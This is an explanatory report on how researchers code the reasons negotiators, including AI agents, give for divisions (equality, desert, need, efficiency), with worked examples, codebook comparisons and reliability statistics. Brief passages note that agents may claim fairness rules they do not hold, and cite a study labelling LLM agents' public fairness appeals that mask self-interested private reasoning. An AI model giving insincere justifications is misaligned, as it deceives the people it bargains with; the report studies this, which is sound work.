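# Coding the reasons given in negotiations: appeals to equality, desert, need and efficiency

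## What are appeals to equality, desert, need and efficiency?

In a negotiation, a justification is a reason that a party gives for a demand, an offer or a refusal. The parties may be people, firms, states or AI systems that bargain on someone's behalf. Many justifications appeal to fairness, and researchers who study bargaining sort these appeals by the principle of division invoked. A party that appeals to equality argues that everyone should receive the same share, while one that appeals to desert argues that shares should depend on contribution, effort or merit. In an appeal to need, the party argues that whoever requires more to reach some minimum or essential purpose should receive more. In an appeal to efficiency, it argues for the division with the largest total benefit. Social scientists call labelling the reasons in a transcript "coding".

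A small example shows how much divisions based on the four principles can differ. Two agents, A and B, have 120 units of computing time to divide. A contributed 80 units and B contributed 40. A needs a minimum of 20 units to run essential services for its users, and B needs a minimum of 70. A gains 3 points of benefit from each unit up to 100 units and nothing from units beyond that. B gains 1 point from each unit. In the formulas below, T is the total, n is the number of agents, c is an agent's own contribution, C is the sum of contributions, m is an agent's own minimum, and M is the sum of the minimums.

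| Appeal | Rule for an agent's share | A's units | B's units | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | T / n | 60 | 60 | 240 |
| Desert | T × c / C | 80 | 40 | 280 |
| Need | m + (T − M) / n | 35 | 85 | 190 |
| Efficiency | A gets the x, up to 100, that maximises 3x + (T − x); B gets the rest | 100 | 20 | 320 |

The need rule gives each agent its minimum, which takes 90 units, and then splits the remaining 30 equally. The efficiency rule gives A 100 units, because each unit moved from B to A adds 2 points to the total until A reaches that amount. A's fair share therefore ranges from 35 to 100 units, depending on the rule, even though neither agent disputes the facts.

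Each formula also involves a choice that a negotiator could contest. Equality of units gives 60 each, but equality of points would give A 30 units and B 90, so that each ends with 90 points. So the parties must first agree on what to treat equally, which Albin (1992), in *Fairness Issues in Negotiation*, counts among the basic problems of the equality principle. Efficiency in the sense used here requires adding A's points to B's, which makes sense only if the two are comparable. Economists also use a weaker notion, Pareto efficiency, which rules out only divisions that could be changed to make one party better off without making the other worse off. All four divisions in the table are Pareto efficient, so the criterion does not distinguish between them.

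Desert depends on what counts as a contribution. Konow (2003), in *Which Is the Fairest One of All?*, describes an experiment in which pairs of subjects earned money by preparing letters for mailing, and a third person, paid a fixed fee, divided their joint earnings. When one subject had earned more by preparing more letters, the third person on average divided the money in proportion to earnings. When both had prepared the same number and their earnings differed only because of an arbitrary rate of pay, 87 per cent of the third persons split the money equally. This suggests that people reward a contribution if the contributor was responsible for it, so A's claim to 80 units would look weaker if A had got them through luck.

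Need is the least settled of the four. In the example, the last 30 units are halved on grounds of equality, since need no longer applies once both minimums are met. Need is harder to apply when the pool can't cover both minimums. Suppose it held only 60 units. Shares in proportion to need would give A about 13 and B about 47. Equal shortfalls would give A 5 and B 55, leaving each 15 units short. Fully meeting as many agents' needs as possible would give A all 20 units it needs and B the other 40. Miller, in *Needs-Based Justice*, compares such rules with the results of surveys and experiments and concludes that no single formula captures what people believe is fair in every case.

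### Where the categories come from

The trio of equality, equity and need comes from social psychology. Albin credits it to work by Morton Deutsch, Gerald Leventhal and Dean Pruitt in the 1970s and early 1980s. Deutsch proposed that the purpose of a relationship favours one of the principles, with equity favoured where the parties chiefly want economic productivity, equality where they want to keep good relations, and need where they care about each other's welfare. The ideas are much older. Albin traces equity to Aristotle and equality to Rousseau, and Miller traces "to each according to their needs" to Marx and other communists.

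Writers on negotiation adopted the principles of equality, equity and need. Welsh (2004), in *Perceptions of Fairness in Negotiation*, applies them to a joint venture between one partner with an idea, time and little capital and another with money. Equality halves the income, and need favours the poorer partner. Equity is the hardest to apply, because the venture needs both contributions and the partners have to decide whose is worth more. Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023), in *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, use the same three principles to describe what a person and a software assistant might mean by negotiating fairly. Welsh also lists generosity, the principle that no one's outcome should exceed the others', and Albin adds precedent and retribution.

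Efficiency came from economics, where economists long weighed it against fairness. Konow treats it as a kind of fairness, and his surveys partially support that view. In one question, two friends share six pies, and one of them enjoys pie twice as much as the other. Of 211 respondents, 40 per cent thought it fairest to give that friend four, while 56 per cent preferred three each. The practical argument for coding efficiency separately is stronger than the philosophical one. Negotiators do say that a resource would do more good in their hands, and that reason fits none of Deutsch's three categories. Pruitt's closest equivalent, which Albin classes as equity, gives each party resources in proportion to how well it can use them. In the example, A would get 90 units under that principle, but 100 if the aim were to maximise the total.

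### Why "desert" and not "equity"

Social psychologists use "equity" for reward in proportion to contribution. Elsewhere the word means fairness in general. Konow's article uses it in both senses. It uses "equity", along with "fairness" and "justice", for whatever an impartial spectator would approve, but it also has an "Equity Principle" of proportional reward. Miller uses "horizontal equity" when discussing how people with different needs fare relative to one another. A coder who files the phrase "an equitable outcome" under equity might therefore record a claim about contribution that the speaker never made.

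"Proportionality" has a different defect, since the term doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. Albin defines the need principle, too, as allocation in proportion to the strength of need. A gets 80 units if shares are proportional to contributions, but about 27 if they are proportional to the two minimums.

"Entitlement" usually suggests a right. The encyclopedia entry *Social Justice* lists "rights or entitlements" separately from "equity or proportionality of rewards", and under the philosopher Robert Nozick's entitlement theory, a holding is just if its owner acquired it justly or received it by free transfer, regardless of effort or merit. But Konow calls a rule that rewards people for the inputs they control the "entitlement formula". A could claim 80 units either because it owned them or because it did the work of supplying them. To distinguish these two reasons, this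 report uses "desert" from here on for what many studies call equity or proportionality.

### Sincere rules and incompatible demands

Suppose A believes in desert and asks for 80 units, while B believes in need and asks for 85. Together they want 165 units, but only 120 exist. Neither has lied or made a mistake about the facts, and each would stand by its rule if their positions were reversed. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that one agent may consider an outcome unfair exploitation while another considers it fair and cooperative, even when all payoffs are completely transparent.

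Such a clash can make agreement impossible. Birkeland and Tungodden (2013), in *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, prove this for a broad class of preferences and illustrate it with a simple one. A bargainer who receives the fraction x of the total, and considers the fraction s fair, has utility

u = x − β(x − s)²

where β is the weight on fairness and a breakdown of talks is worth 0. A purely self-interested bargainer has β = 0 and prefers any positive share to a breakdown. As β rises, the smallest acceptable share climbs towards s. If the two fair shares add up to exactly the whole, some agreement always exists. If they add up to more, high enough weights on both sides leave none.

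In the computing example, A considers 80/120 a fair share for A, and B considers 85/120 a fair share for B. If both give fairness a weight of β = 8, A refuses anything under about 52 units and B anything under about 56, so they can still agree if A takes between 52 and 64. At β = 15 the minimums rise to about 58 and 63, and no division of 120 satisfies both. Birkeland and Tungodden cite average weights of 6.0 and 7.7 from earlier experiments, so A and B would have to care about fairness roughly twice as much as the average subject before a deal became impossible. When the claims are larger, agreement becomes impossible at lower weights. In the paper's illustration, one bargainer considers four fifths fair, based on the quantity each produced, and the other considers three quarters fair, based on its market value. They cannot agree at β = 8, though both are appealing to desert.

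In Birkeland's experiment, participants typed text for pay at a randomly assigned high or low rate, then bargained in pairs over their joint earnings. All 15 pairs with the same output and rate split equally, and only one took more than five rounds. Of the 97 pairs that differed in output or rate, 22 took more than five rounds. The comparison group is small, but the difference is in the direction the theory predicts.

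A mediator would handle this dispute differently from one driven by greed or bluffing. Someone who is bluffing about their needs or alternatives may give way when the other side checks the facts, and someone who just wants more may settle once it is clear they won't get it. Neither approach resolves a disagreement about the rule itself. The mediator can instead discuss the principles or propose a mixture, such as covering both minimums and dividing the remaining 30 units by contribution, which gives A 40 and B 80. Whether A accepts depends on how much it minds getting less than 80. Treaties contain such mixtures. Albin describes how the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer combined cuts in proportion to each country's 1986 emissions with aid and a ten-year exemption for developing countries.

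Artificial agents can fail when they don't make this distinction. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) separately trained agents to pursue different welfare functions, which are formulas for ranking outcomes for the group as a whole. One game has two cooperative outcomes, with payoffs of 4 and 1 or 2 and 2, and the players get nothing if they fail to coordinate. The 4-and-1 outcome has the larger total, while the 2-and-2 outcome is better for the worse-off player. Agents with different welfare functions did much worse together than agents with the same one. In a more complex game, some agents treated an opponent's moves as defection and punished them, although the opponent was pursuing its own impartial welfare function.

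Stastny and colleagues then built agents that accept several welfare functions and check whether an opponent is merely following a different one before punishing it. In the simpler game, coordination now failed only when the two agents had no acceptable welfare function in common. But an agent willing to play by either of two rules ends up with whichever one a stubborn opponent insists on, which gives a negotiator a motive to claim to hold a fairness rule it does not.

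### The stated rule and the operative rule

An agent's stated rule is the principle of division it appeals to in its justifications. Its operative rule is the principle or self-interested policy that generates its offers. Faithfulness is how closely the two match.

The message "I supplied two thirds of the units, so I should have 80" appeals to desert. If A means it, A would have asked for only 40 had the contributions been reversed. But A may instead want as much as it can get, and expect B to resist an argument from contribution less than one from efficiency. Albin observes that when several fairness norms seem to apply, each party will often choose the norm, and the interpretation of it, that best serves its interests. She also argues that this tactic could not work unless people valued fairness to some degree, which is a reason to doubt that all such appeals are insincere. A's request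 for 80, when efficiency would have supported 100, is slight evidence that A is sincere, but a shrewd bargainer might make the same request.

In either case, a coder who follows the codebook (the written definitions of the categories) will correctly label the message an appeal to desert, because coding records only the rule the negotiator states. Evidence about the rule the negotiator actually follows has to come from the offers, especially from how they change when the contributions, needs or benefits change.

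## How is a stated reason assigned to a category?

A coder labels a reason by comparing a stretch of text with the definitions in a codebook. In *From Words to Numbers*, Srnka and Koeszegi (2007) first divide the text into units, then build the categories, and then code. They note that few authors explain the first two steps. They illustrate the procedure with 40 online negotiations over price, quality, delivery and payment, each between a European and a Taiwanese student.

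### Units and labels

The unit of coding can be a single idea, a message, a bargaining round or a whole conversation. Srnka and Koeszegi chose the single idea, which they call a thought unit, because their students put several ideas into each message. One student offered $4.12 with delivery and payment terms, said the other side would surely find it "a fair offer", and added sarcastically, "If not, you really know much about fairness!" This passage has three units, an offer, an argument and an expression of emotion. Two coders divided the messages separately, wrote rules for the passages they had divided differently, and then divided the messages again.

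Larger coding units take less work but lose detail. *Communication in Multilateral Bargaining with Joint Production* (Baranski and Cox, 2019) reports an experiment in which groups of three invested tokens in a common fund, which grew by 80 per cent. A randomly chosen member then proposed how to divide it, and a majority had to approve. In some sessions the proposer could first chat privately with each of the other two. For each chat in each bargaining round, coders recorded whether each of the two people used a given argument, so calling for equal shares five times in one chat counted the same as doing so once.

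Counting messages and counting parties can give different totals. Suppose party A appeals to desert in four messages and party B appeals to need in one. If researchers count messages, desert is four times as common as need, but if they count parties, the two are equally common. Counting parties is safer for finding out which principle each party invokes, because repetition doesn't inflate the result.

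Researchers also have to decide whether a unit can have more than one label. *Coding actions in social interaction* notes that the codes in a good scheme are supposed to be mutually exclusive, but speakers often do several things in one utterance. Srnka and Koeszegi could give each unit a single label because their units were small. In *CaSiNo*, Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) kept longer units and allowed several labels for each.

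The CaSiNo corpus contains 1,030 typed negotiations between online workers playing neighbours at a campsite. The two players divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each player gets a random order of priority for the three items, which makes a package worth 5, 4 or 3 points. Before negotiating, the player thinks up reasons for that order, such as a long hike or a bonfire with friends. Three members of the research team labelled 396 of the dialogues, treating everything a player sends in one turn as a single unit. One turn has four labels because the player makes small talk, asks for firewood for themselves, asks for it for their group, and asks what the other player wants.

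Negotiators often combine fairness arguments, so it makes sense to allow several labels. But coders may then mistakenly apply two labels to one argument when two principles lead to the same division. If A and B had supplied 60 units each, A might say, "We put in the same, so let's take the same." The shares are equal, but A justifies them by the contributions, so the label should be desert. The coder can record the equal offer in a separate column.

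### Writing and testing the rules

A codebook entry needs a definition, rules for what counts and what doesn't, and examples. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) defines its fairness tag unusually explicitly. Pairs of language models negotiated over shared resources that they needed for private projects, and another language model labelled each round. A message counts as a "fairness appeal" only if the agent explicitly mentions fairness, equality, balance, compromise or something similar, and does so to justify, propose, evaluate or settle a plan. The mention must also concern the coordination problem and not just be polite.

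Researchers can borrow categories from an existing scheme, but general schemes for coding negotiations rarely distinguish between principles such as desert and need. *Content analysis in negotiation research* (Harris, 1996) reviews schemes by Laurie Weingart and her colleagues in which "substantiation" is a single category, so "I did most of the work" and "I can't manage on less" get the same code. Other schemes in the review have "normative appeals", which separate appeals to norms from other arguments, but one of them groups negative normative appeals with threats. *NegotiAct* (Jäckel, Zerres and colleagues, 2024) combines 89 earlier schemes into 47 mutually exclusive codes, which researchers can split into finer ones without losing the link to the original. Anyone studying fairness would need to do this to separate supporting arguments by principle.

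It is better to split a broad category before coding starts. Srnka and Koeszegi point out that researchers can easily merge fine categories later but must recode the material to divide a broad one. However, coders find fine categories harder to tell apart and agree less often.

Trial coding shows where the definitions fail. Srnka and Koeszegi added temporary "other" categories for anything that didn't fit. Coders put sarcastic remarks there, but these were too few to justify a new category, so the researchers wrote a rule placing them under negative emotions. They also compared the two coders' labels in a table. Both coders called 85 units persuasive, but they disagreed on another 158, which one called persuasive and the other called task-oriented, a category for exchanging information and solving problems. The researchers rewrote the definitions and cut the number of subcategories from 56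 to 40.

Theory may also suggest a category of reason that no participant gives. Neuhofer (2021), in *Let's chat about justice in a fair distribution experiment*, expected some participants to claim more because of their stronger position. Some groups divided the money that way, but nobody argued for it in the chats, so the codebook has no label for it.

Once the rules are stable, each coder labels the material alone. Chawla and colleagues revised their guidelines on 5 dialogues and measured agreement on 10 others. On the original 5, the coders might have agreed only because they had already discussed the answers. Baranski and Cox hired two students and gave them the same written instructions. *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?* (Baranski, Cooper and Lee, 2026) describes a method for coding with language models instead.

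Coders need to know the facts available to the negotiators, such as contributions and minimums, but they should not see the final division. A coder who knows that the parties split the money equally may read "that's fair" as an appeal to equality. Appeals to equality would then appear to lead to equal splits, partly because the coder used the split to choose the label. Yao and colleagues gave their model the outcome and rewards of every round along with the messages. The model needed the final purchases for some labels, such as one for broken agreements, but not for the fairness tag. Labelling fairness in a separate pass, from the messages alone, would avoid the problem.

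### How four codebooks word their categories

Neuhofer's participants divided 24 points among three people. The person in the middle could make a deal with either of the others, and a deal between two people fixed the shares of all three. Each person had a publicly known threshold, and only those whose share reached it could earn more in a second task. The table compares Neuhofer's labels with those of the other three codebooks.

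| Codebook | Equality | Desert | Need | Fairness, no principle named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baranski and Cox | "Equality": equal parts for all three members | "Proportionality": shares in proportion to contributions | No label | No label |
| Neuhofer | Separate labels for three-way and two-way equality | No label | "Need neutral" and "need negative" | "Fairness positive" and "fairness negative" |
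| Chawla and colleagues | No label | No label | "Self-Need" for the player, "Other-Need" for someone else, such as the player's children | "Vouch-Fairness" |
| Yao and colleagues | Part of "fairness appeal" | No label | No label | Part of "fairness appeal" |

The gaps mostly reflect the tasks. The members of Baranski and Cox's groups had made contributions but had no assigned needs. Neuhofer's participants had needs but had contributed nothing, and the campers hadn't contributed anything either. Coding a negotiation like the computing example in the previous section, where the parties differ in contributions, needs and benefits, requires labels from more than one of these codebooks, as well as a label for efficiency, which none of them has. CaSiNo's "Coordination" comes closest, with the example "Let's try to make a deal that benefits us both!", but a deal can benefit both sides without producing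 the largest total.

Small differences in how categories are defined can also affect coding. Baranski and Cox's equality label applies when a member "states" that the fund should be split equally, while their proportionality label applies when a member "argues" for a proportional split. Taken literally, a member who proposes equal shares without arguing for them is coded as appealing to equality, but one who proposes a proportional split must argue for it to receive the proportionality label.

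Chawla and colleagues define Vouch-Fairness as a callout to fairness "for personal benefit". The label covers "this deal is not fair" and complaints that never mention fairness, such as "this does not leave me with anything". The coder therefore has to judge whom the remark benefits as well as its content. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) goes further, with a label for public appeals to fairness that accompany self-interested private reasoning. Yao and colleagues tell their coder to base the tag only on public messages and not to judge sincerity. That works better for later comparing the rule an agent states with the rule it acts on, because including a motive in the label would settle part of the comparison in advance.

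### Difficult cases

Yao and colleagues exclude phrases like "sounds fair" unless they support a concrete choice, as in "I agree to 5/5 this round to keep things fair." Neuhofer uses separate fairness labels, so coders don't have to assign such remarks to a principle. Baranski and Cox sometimes infer a principle. In one of their chats, a voter reports having contributed 50 tokens, and the proposer gives a figure of 15 and promises to "distribute fairly". Baranski and Cox code the proposer as implying proportionality. That seems right, because the two had just been comparing contributions, and the voter went on to ask for 90 tokens, exactly 1.8 times 50. A reasonable rule is to infer a principle from the surrounding messages but never from the size of an offer, and to use the label "unspecified fairness" when the messages don't make the principle clear.

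Someone who says only "five each" has proposed an equal split without giving a reason for it. The speaker may believe in equality, or may just want a round number that the other side will probably accept. Yao and colleagues don't tag an equal split unless the agent also expresses the idea of fairness in words. But "equal split" is on their list of qualifying terms, so "let's do an equal split" could count when "five each" doesn't. Baranski and Cox's wording would include both, so the two studies' counts are not directly comparable. "No reason given" is the most accurate label for either phrase.

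Coders also need to check who is included in a proposed split. One of Baranski and Cox's proposers suggests splitting the fund "evenly" with one voter and leaving the third member with nothing. Baranski and Cox use this as an example of forming a minimum winning coalition, the smallest group that can pass a proposal. It would not meet their definition of equality, which requires equal parts for all three members.

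**Need and preference.** CaSiNo's need labels are broad. The instructions tell players that the campsite has already provided the essentials and that they are negotiating for extras. "We like to have bigger fires" receives a need label, and so does a player's statement that they can't stand the cold and badly need firewood. This report limits need to a minimum or an essential purpose, so only the second statement is an appeal to need. Using the word "need" doesn't make a statement an appeal to need. Chawla and colleagues give "Hello, I need supplies for the trip!" as an example of an utterance with no strategy. A coder can ask what the speaker says will happen without the item. If the speaker says only that the trip will be less enjoyable, the reason is a preference.

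**Efficiency and self-interest.** "It's worth more to me" supports an appeal to efficiency if it means "more than it is to you", because it then compares the parties. It could also mean "more than the other items are to me", which shows only the speaker's priorities. Yao and colleagues' transcripts contain clear examples of both kinds of reason. One agent asks for six units of stone because it could then complete a project twice for a reward of 18. This reason is self-interested, since it mentions only the agent's own gain. Another proposes an exchange so that "you can run your project more efficiently and we both avoid waste", which appeals to efficiency because it concerns the benefit to both. If the context doesn't show which meaning of "worth more to me" is intended, self-interest is the safer label.

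**Desert and bargaining power.** Neuhofer distinguishes equity, which rewards a person's input, from entitlement, which rewards status. Some earlier experiments had described the advantages of a strong bargaining position as equity, even though a computer had assigned the positions at random. "I'm in the middle, so I should get more" is therefore not an appeal to desert. Powerful people can still appeal to desert, though. Baranski and Cox mention that the members of Nirvana split their songwriting royalties equally until the singer, Kurt Cobain, negotiated a 75 per cent share on the grounds that he had written most of the songs. That is an appeal to desert because it cites his contribution, even though his importance to the band may have helped him get his way.

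Chawla and colleagues use a separate label, "Undervalue-Partner", for players who play down the other side's need, for example by suggesting that the other side could buy supplies at a nearby store. These players aren't claiming any need themselves, so counting the remark as an appeal to need would credit them with a principle that may have come up only because the other side raised it. A coder can label the remark "need, disputed" instead, and can label attacks on other principles the same way. When one of Baranski and Cox's proposers suggests an even split, the voter replies that "if we split evenly we gotta contribute evenly". This reply disputes equality and appeals to desert, so it should be labeled both "equality, disputed" and "desert".

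A coder should credit a speaker with a principle only if the speaker uses it to support a proposal or an acceptance, so merely repeating the other side's argument doesn't count. In CaSiNo's sample dialogue, one player tells the other, "you guys did say you did not care much about large fires", and asks for all the firewood. The annotators label this Undervalue-Partner because the player is using the other side's words against it. Earlier, the other player responds warmly when the first mentions liking big fires, and the annotators label that Empathy. Neither player is claiming a need by repeating what the other said. In Yao and colleagues' example of a fairness appeal, both agents count as appealing to fairness because each gives it as its own reason for taking five units.

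### Reasons that don't appeal to fairness

Many arguments invoke none of the four principles. The codebook needs a residual category for them, preferably with subtypes, because a single "other" code would group threats with reminders of last year's deal. Srnka and Koeszegi's tactical labels include pressure, appeals to authority and mentions of alternative suppliers. An alternative supplier is an outside option, meaning what a party can get if the talks fail. Baranski and Cox use the label "competition" when a proposer plays the voters off against each other or a voter offers to undercut the other.

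In Yao and colleagues' game, both agents get nothing if their combined purchases exceed the supply. An agent that warns the other about this is explaining the rules, and the codebook counts the warning as "threatening language" only if the agent uses it to coerce. For example, an agent makes a threat if it says it will buy all ten units of a resource unless the other promises to take only four.

An appeal to precedent can also be an appeal to equality. When Neuhofer's groups stayed together for several rounds and didn't have enough points to meet everyone's threshold, the members of some groups took turns meeting theirs. "You got yours last time" might then be an appeal to equality, meaning that everyone should come out even over the rounds. "Let's do what we did last time" appeals only to precedent, whatever principle the earlier division followed.

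### A coded dialogue

Suppose A and B are negotiating over the 120 units of computing time from the previous section. A supplied 80 units and B supplied 40, but B needs at least 70. Each message is coded as one unit and can have several labels.

| Line | Message | Label | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, B | "How about 60 each?" | No reason given | The offer is equal, but B doesn't say why it should be. |
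| 2, A | "I supplied two thirds of the units, so I should have 80." | Desert | A ties the share to the contribution. |
| 3, B | "My users lose essential services if I get less than 70." | Need | B names a minimum and what it is for. |
| 4, A | "You could switch some of those services off for a week." | Need, disputed | A questions B's minimum without claiming a need. |
| 5, B | "You only supplied more because you were given more to start with." | Desert, disputed | B repeats A's argument in order to reject it. |
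| 6, A | "Well, the extra units are worth a lot to me." | Other: self-interest | A doesn't mention B's benefit or the total. |
| 7, B | "If we can't agree, I can rent 70 units elsewhere." | Other: outside option | B refers to what it can get without a deal. |
| 8, A | "A unit earns 3 points with me and 1 with you, and I put in twice as much." | Efficiency; desert | A compares the benefits, then adds a separate argument from contribution. |
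| 9, B | "Last month we covered both minimums first. Let's do that again." | Other: precedent | B's reason is past practice. The label would include need if B argued that minimums ought to come first. |
| 10, A | "All right, 50 for me and 70 for you. That's fair." | Unspecified fairness | A may have accepted B's need, or may be worried that B will rent elsewhere. |

A's reply in line 10 doesn't count as an appeal to need, because A never accepts B's argument from need and the size of an offer isn't evidence of the reason for it. Coders are more likely to disagree about this line than any other, since B has been arguing from need and 70 is exactly B's minimum.

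The other codebooks would give different results. Under Baranski and Cox's wording, line 1 would be an appeal to equality. Coders following Chawla and colleagues would probably label line 4 Undervalue-Partner and line 10 Vouch-Fairness, and might label line 6 Self-Need. If the dialogue were one round of Yao and colleagues' game, only A would get the fairness tag, because of line 10. The coding would not record B's claim of need or either of A's appeals to desert.

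## How far do human coders agree?

Two coders who work separately from the same codebook will sometimes label a message differently. The simplest measure of their agreement is the percentage of messages they label alike, but it misleads for rare appeals. If 14 messages in 200 appeal to need, someone who never uses the need label will still agree with a careful coder on 93 per cent of the messages. Researchers therefore usually report inter-rater reliability as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which both correct for chance agreement.

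### Kappa and alpha

Cohen's kappa compares two coders:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of messages on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree if each applied the label to the same number of messages but chose them at random. The top of the fraction is therefore the agreement beyond chance, and the bottom is the most agreement beyond chance that is possible. Kappa is 1 when the coders agree on every message, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

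Suppose two coders decide whether each of 200 messages appeals to need.

| | Second coder: need | Second coder: not need | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: need | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| First coder: not need | 6 | 182 | 188 |
| Total | 14 | 186 | 200 |

The two coders agree on 190 of the 200 messages, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.95. The first coder uses the label "need" for 6 per cent of messages and the second for 7 per cent. By chance, both would use it for 0.06 × 0.07 = 0.0042 of the messages, and neither would use it for 0.94 × 0.93 = 0.8742. The agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is the sum of these, 0.8784. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.8784) / (1 − 0.8784) = 0.0716 / 0.1216, or about 0.59.

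Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement the coders actually show, and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if someone shuffled all their labels and dealt them out at random. For labels that have no natural order, such as need and desert, the two terms are:

Dₒ = (1/n) × Σ dᵤ / (mᵤ − 1), added up over the messages

Dₑ = Σ nₖ(n − nₖ) / (n(n − 1)), added up over the labels

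In the first formula, mᵤ is the number of coders who labelled message u, and dᵤ is the number of pairs among them who chose different labels, counting each pair twice. In the second, nₖ is how often the coders used label k. In both, n is the total number of labels given. A message that only one person coded is left out, because it has no second label to compare. If one of three coders skips a message, the other two still count, which is why alpha can be used with missing labels and any number of coders.

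Of the 400 labels in the example, 26 are "need" and 374 are "not need". Dₒ is 0.05 and Dₑ is 2 × 26 × 374 / (400 × 399), or about 0.122, so alpha is also 0.59. Kappa uses each coder's own rate of "need" labels and alpha pools the two rates, but this makes little difference when the rates are close.

Both measures assume that a coder chooses exactly one option for each message, but some messages make more than one appeal. For example, "A unit earns 3 points with me and 1 with you, and I put in twice as much" appeals to efficiency and to desert. Suppose one coder gives it both labels and the other gives it only desert. If each of the 16 possible combinations of the four labels is its own category, this counts as complete disagreement, even though both coders saw the appeal to desert. Treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question, as in the need example, and calculating a figure for each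 is better.

Separate figures for each category are also more useful to a reader interested in justifications, because overall agreement can be high even when agreement on the difficult categories is much lower. Srnka and Koeszegi report a kappa of 0.84 for their revised scheme as a whole. The figure is about 0.94 for greetings, sign-offs and other formalities, but 0.69 for persuasive arguments and 0.55 for tactics such as threats and promises.

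### Do kappa and alpha treat rare labels unfairly?

Suppose the coders again disagree about ten messages, but need is much more common. Both say "need" for 95 messages, neither does for 95, and each coder alone says it for another five. Raw agreement is still 95 per cent, but chance agreement falls to 0.50, so kappa rises from 0.59 to 0.90.

Kappa can be low for a rare code even when coders agree on most items. This matters for fairness arguments because negotiators may use some of them in only a few messages. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) gives an example from outside bargaining. Two people coded conversations with an AI reflection agent, and kappa was at least 0.65 for all but the two rarest of the twelve codes. The effect doesn't go away in large samples. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two language models agreed on 97 per cent of 62,096 answers, but kappa was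 only 0.60 because the label applied to about 5 per cent of the answers.

Some researchers conclude that kappa penalises coders for the material they happen to be coding. One alternative is prevalence-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* reports for its two rare codes. For a yes-or-no label, PABAK always sets chance agreement at one half, so it equals 2pₒ − 1. It is 0.90 in both versions of the need example. Another alternative, AC1, devised by the statistician Kilem Gwet, has the same form as kappa but sets chance agreement (pₑ) at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of messages to which the two coders give the label. When need is rare, q is 0.065, chance agreement is about 0.12 and AC1 is 0.94, slightly higher than the 0.90 it gives when need is common.

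The complaint about kappa is partly justified. Two coders might each classify about 97.5 per cent of messages correctly, whether or not the message appeals to need, and make their mistakes independently. Their kappa would be about 0.90 if half the messages appealed to need, but about 0.64 if only 5 per cent did, even though the coders were equally skilled in both cases.

But their labels are less useful in the second case. When half the messages appeal to need, only 2.5 per cent of the messages that a coder labels "need" are mistakes. When 5 per cent do, about a third are mistakes, because there are many more messages that the coder could wrongly include. This matters to anyone studying appeals to need, and kappa partly reflects it, but AC1 does not. The person who never uses the need label would get an AC1 of 0.92 and a kappa of 0 when compared with the coder who uses it 14 times.

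So a low kappa for a rare appeal doesn't prove that the coders were careless, but it is a good reason to distrust the labels. The table of counts is the most informative thing to publish. In the original example, it shows that both coders saw an appeal to need in only 8 of the 18 messages where at least one did. The agreement of 95 per cent and the kappa of 0.59 show this less clearly.

Switching from kappa to alpha doesn't help. Dowie, De Bruijn and De Mattos (2022), in *A Coding Scheme for Studying Group Interactions in International Negotiations*, prefer alpha partly because it accounts for how often coders use each category. But kappa's chance term also depends on those frequencies, and the two measures are equally low in the example.

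Rare labels also make the estimate less certain. By a standard approximation, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the kappa of 0.59 runs from about 0.34 to 0.84, and the one for 0.90 from about 0.84 to 0.96. Small samples have the same effect even when the label isn't rare. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), two people rated how clear the goals were in 60 sequences of prompts. Their kappa, which counted near misses as partial agreement, was 0.70, with a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.84.

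### What studies of negotiation report

The table gives published figures for the coding schemes described in the previous section.

| Study | Material | Label | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chawla and colleagues | 10 dialogues, about 120 utterances, three coders | Other-Need | α = 0.89 |
| | | Self-Need | α = 0.75 |
| | | Vouch-Fairness | α = 0.62 |
| | | Coordination | α = 0.42 |
| Baranski and Cox | 1,964 possible uses of each argument, two coders | Proportionality | κ = 0.61 |
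| | | Minimum winning coalition | κ = 0.78 |
| Srnka and Koeszegi | 40 online negotiations, 3,560 units, two coders | Persuasive arguments | κ = 0.69 |
| *NegotiAct* | 18 videotaped negotiations | All 47 codes together | κ = 0.80 |

The differences in agreement within CaSiNo probably come from the labels' definitions, since rarity can't explain them. In the full set of 4,615 labelled utterances, Vouch-Fairness appears 439 times and Other-Need 409 times, yet their alphas are 0.62 and 0.89. A coder can usually recognise Other-Need from a mention of children or the rest of the group, but Vouch-Fairness requires a judgement about whom the remark benefits. Coordination is more common than either, at 579 uses, but its alpha is only 0.42. Chawla and colleagues left both Coordination and Empathy, which has the same alpha, out of their analysis because they considered them too subjective. Coordination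 is the closest label to an appeal to efficiency in any of these schemes, so such appeals may also be hard to code reliably.

The CaSiNo figures also come from only ten dialogues. If these were typical, they contained about 11 uses each of Vouch-Fairness and Other-Need, but only three or four of Undervalue-Partner, the label for playing down the other side's need. Its alpha of 0.72 could easily have been very different with another ten dialogues.

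Baranski and Cox used a much larger sample. Raw agreement was above 90 per cent for every category, and kappa was above 0.52 for all but competition, the label for playing voters off against each other. Competition was also the rarest argument in the main coding, appearing in at most about 3 per cent of bargaining rounds for either role. The low kappa may be partly due to this rarity, but the few chats with that label are still a poor basis for conclusions.

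The *NegotiAct* figure isn't directly comparable with the others. It covers all the codes at once, including many that have nothing to do with fairness, and it comes from video, where facial expressions and tone of voice can help coders decide whether a remark is a threat or a joke. Srnka and Koeszegi attribute some of their difficulty coding tactics in typed messages to the lack of such cues.

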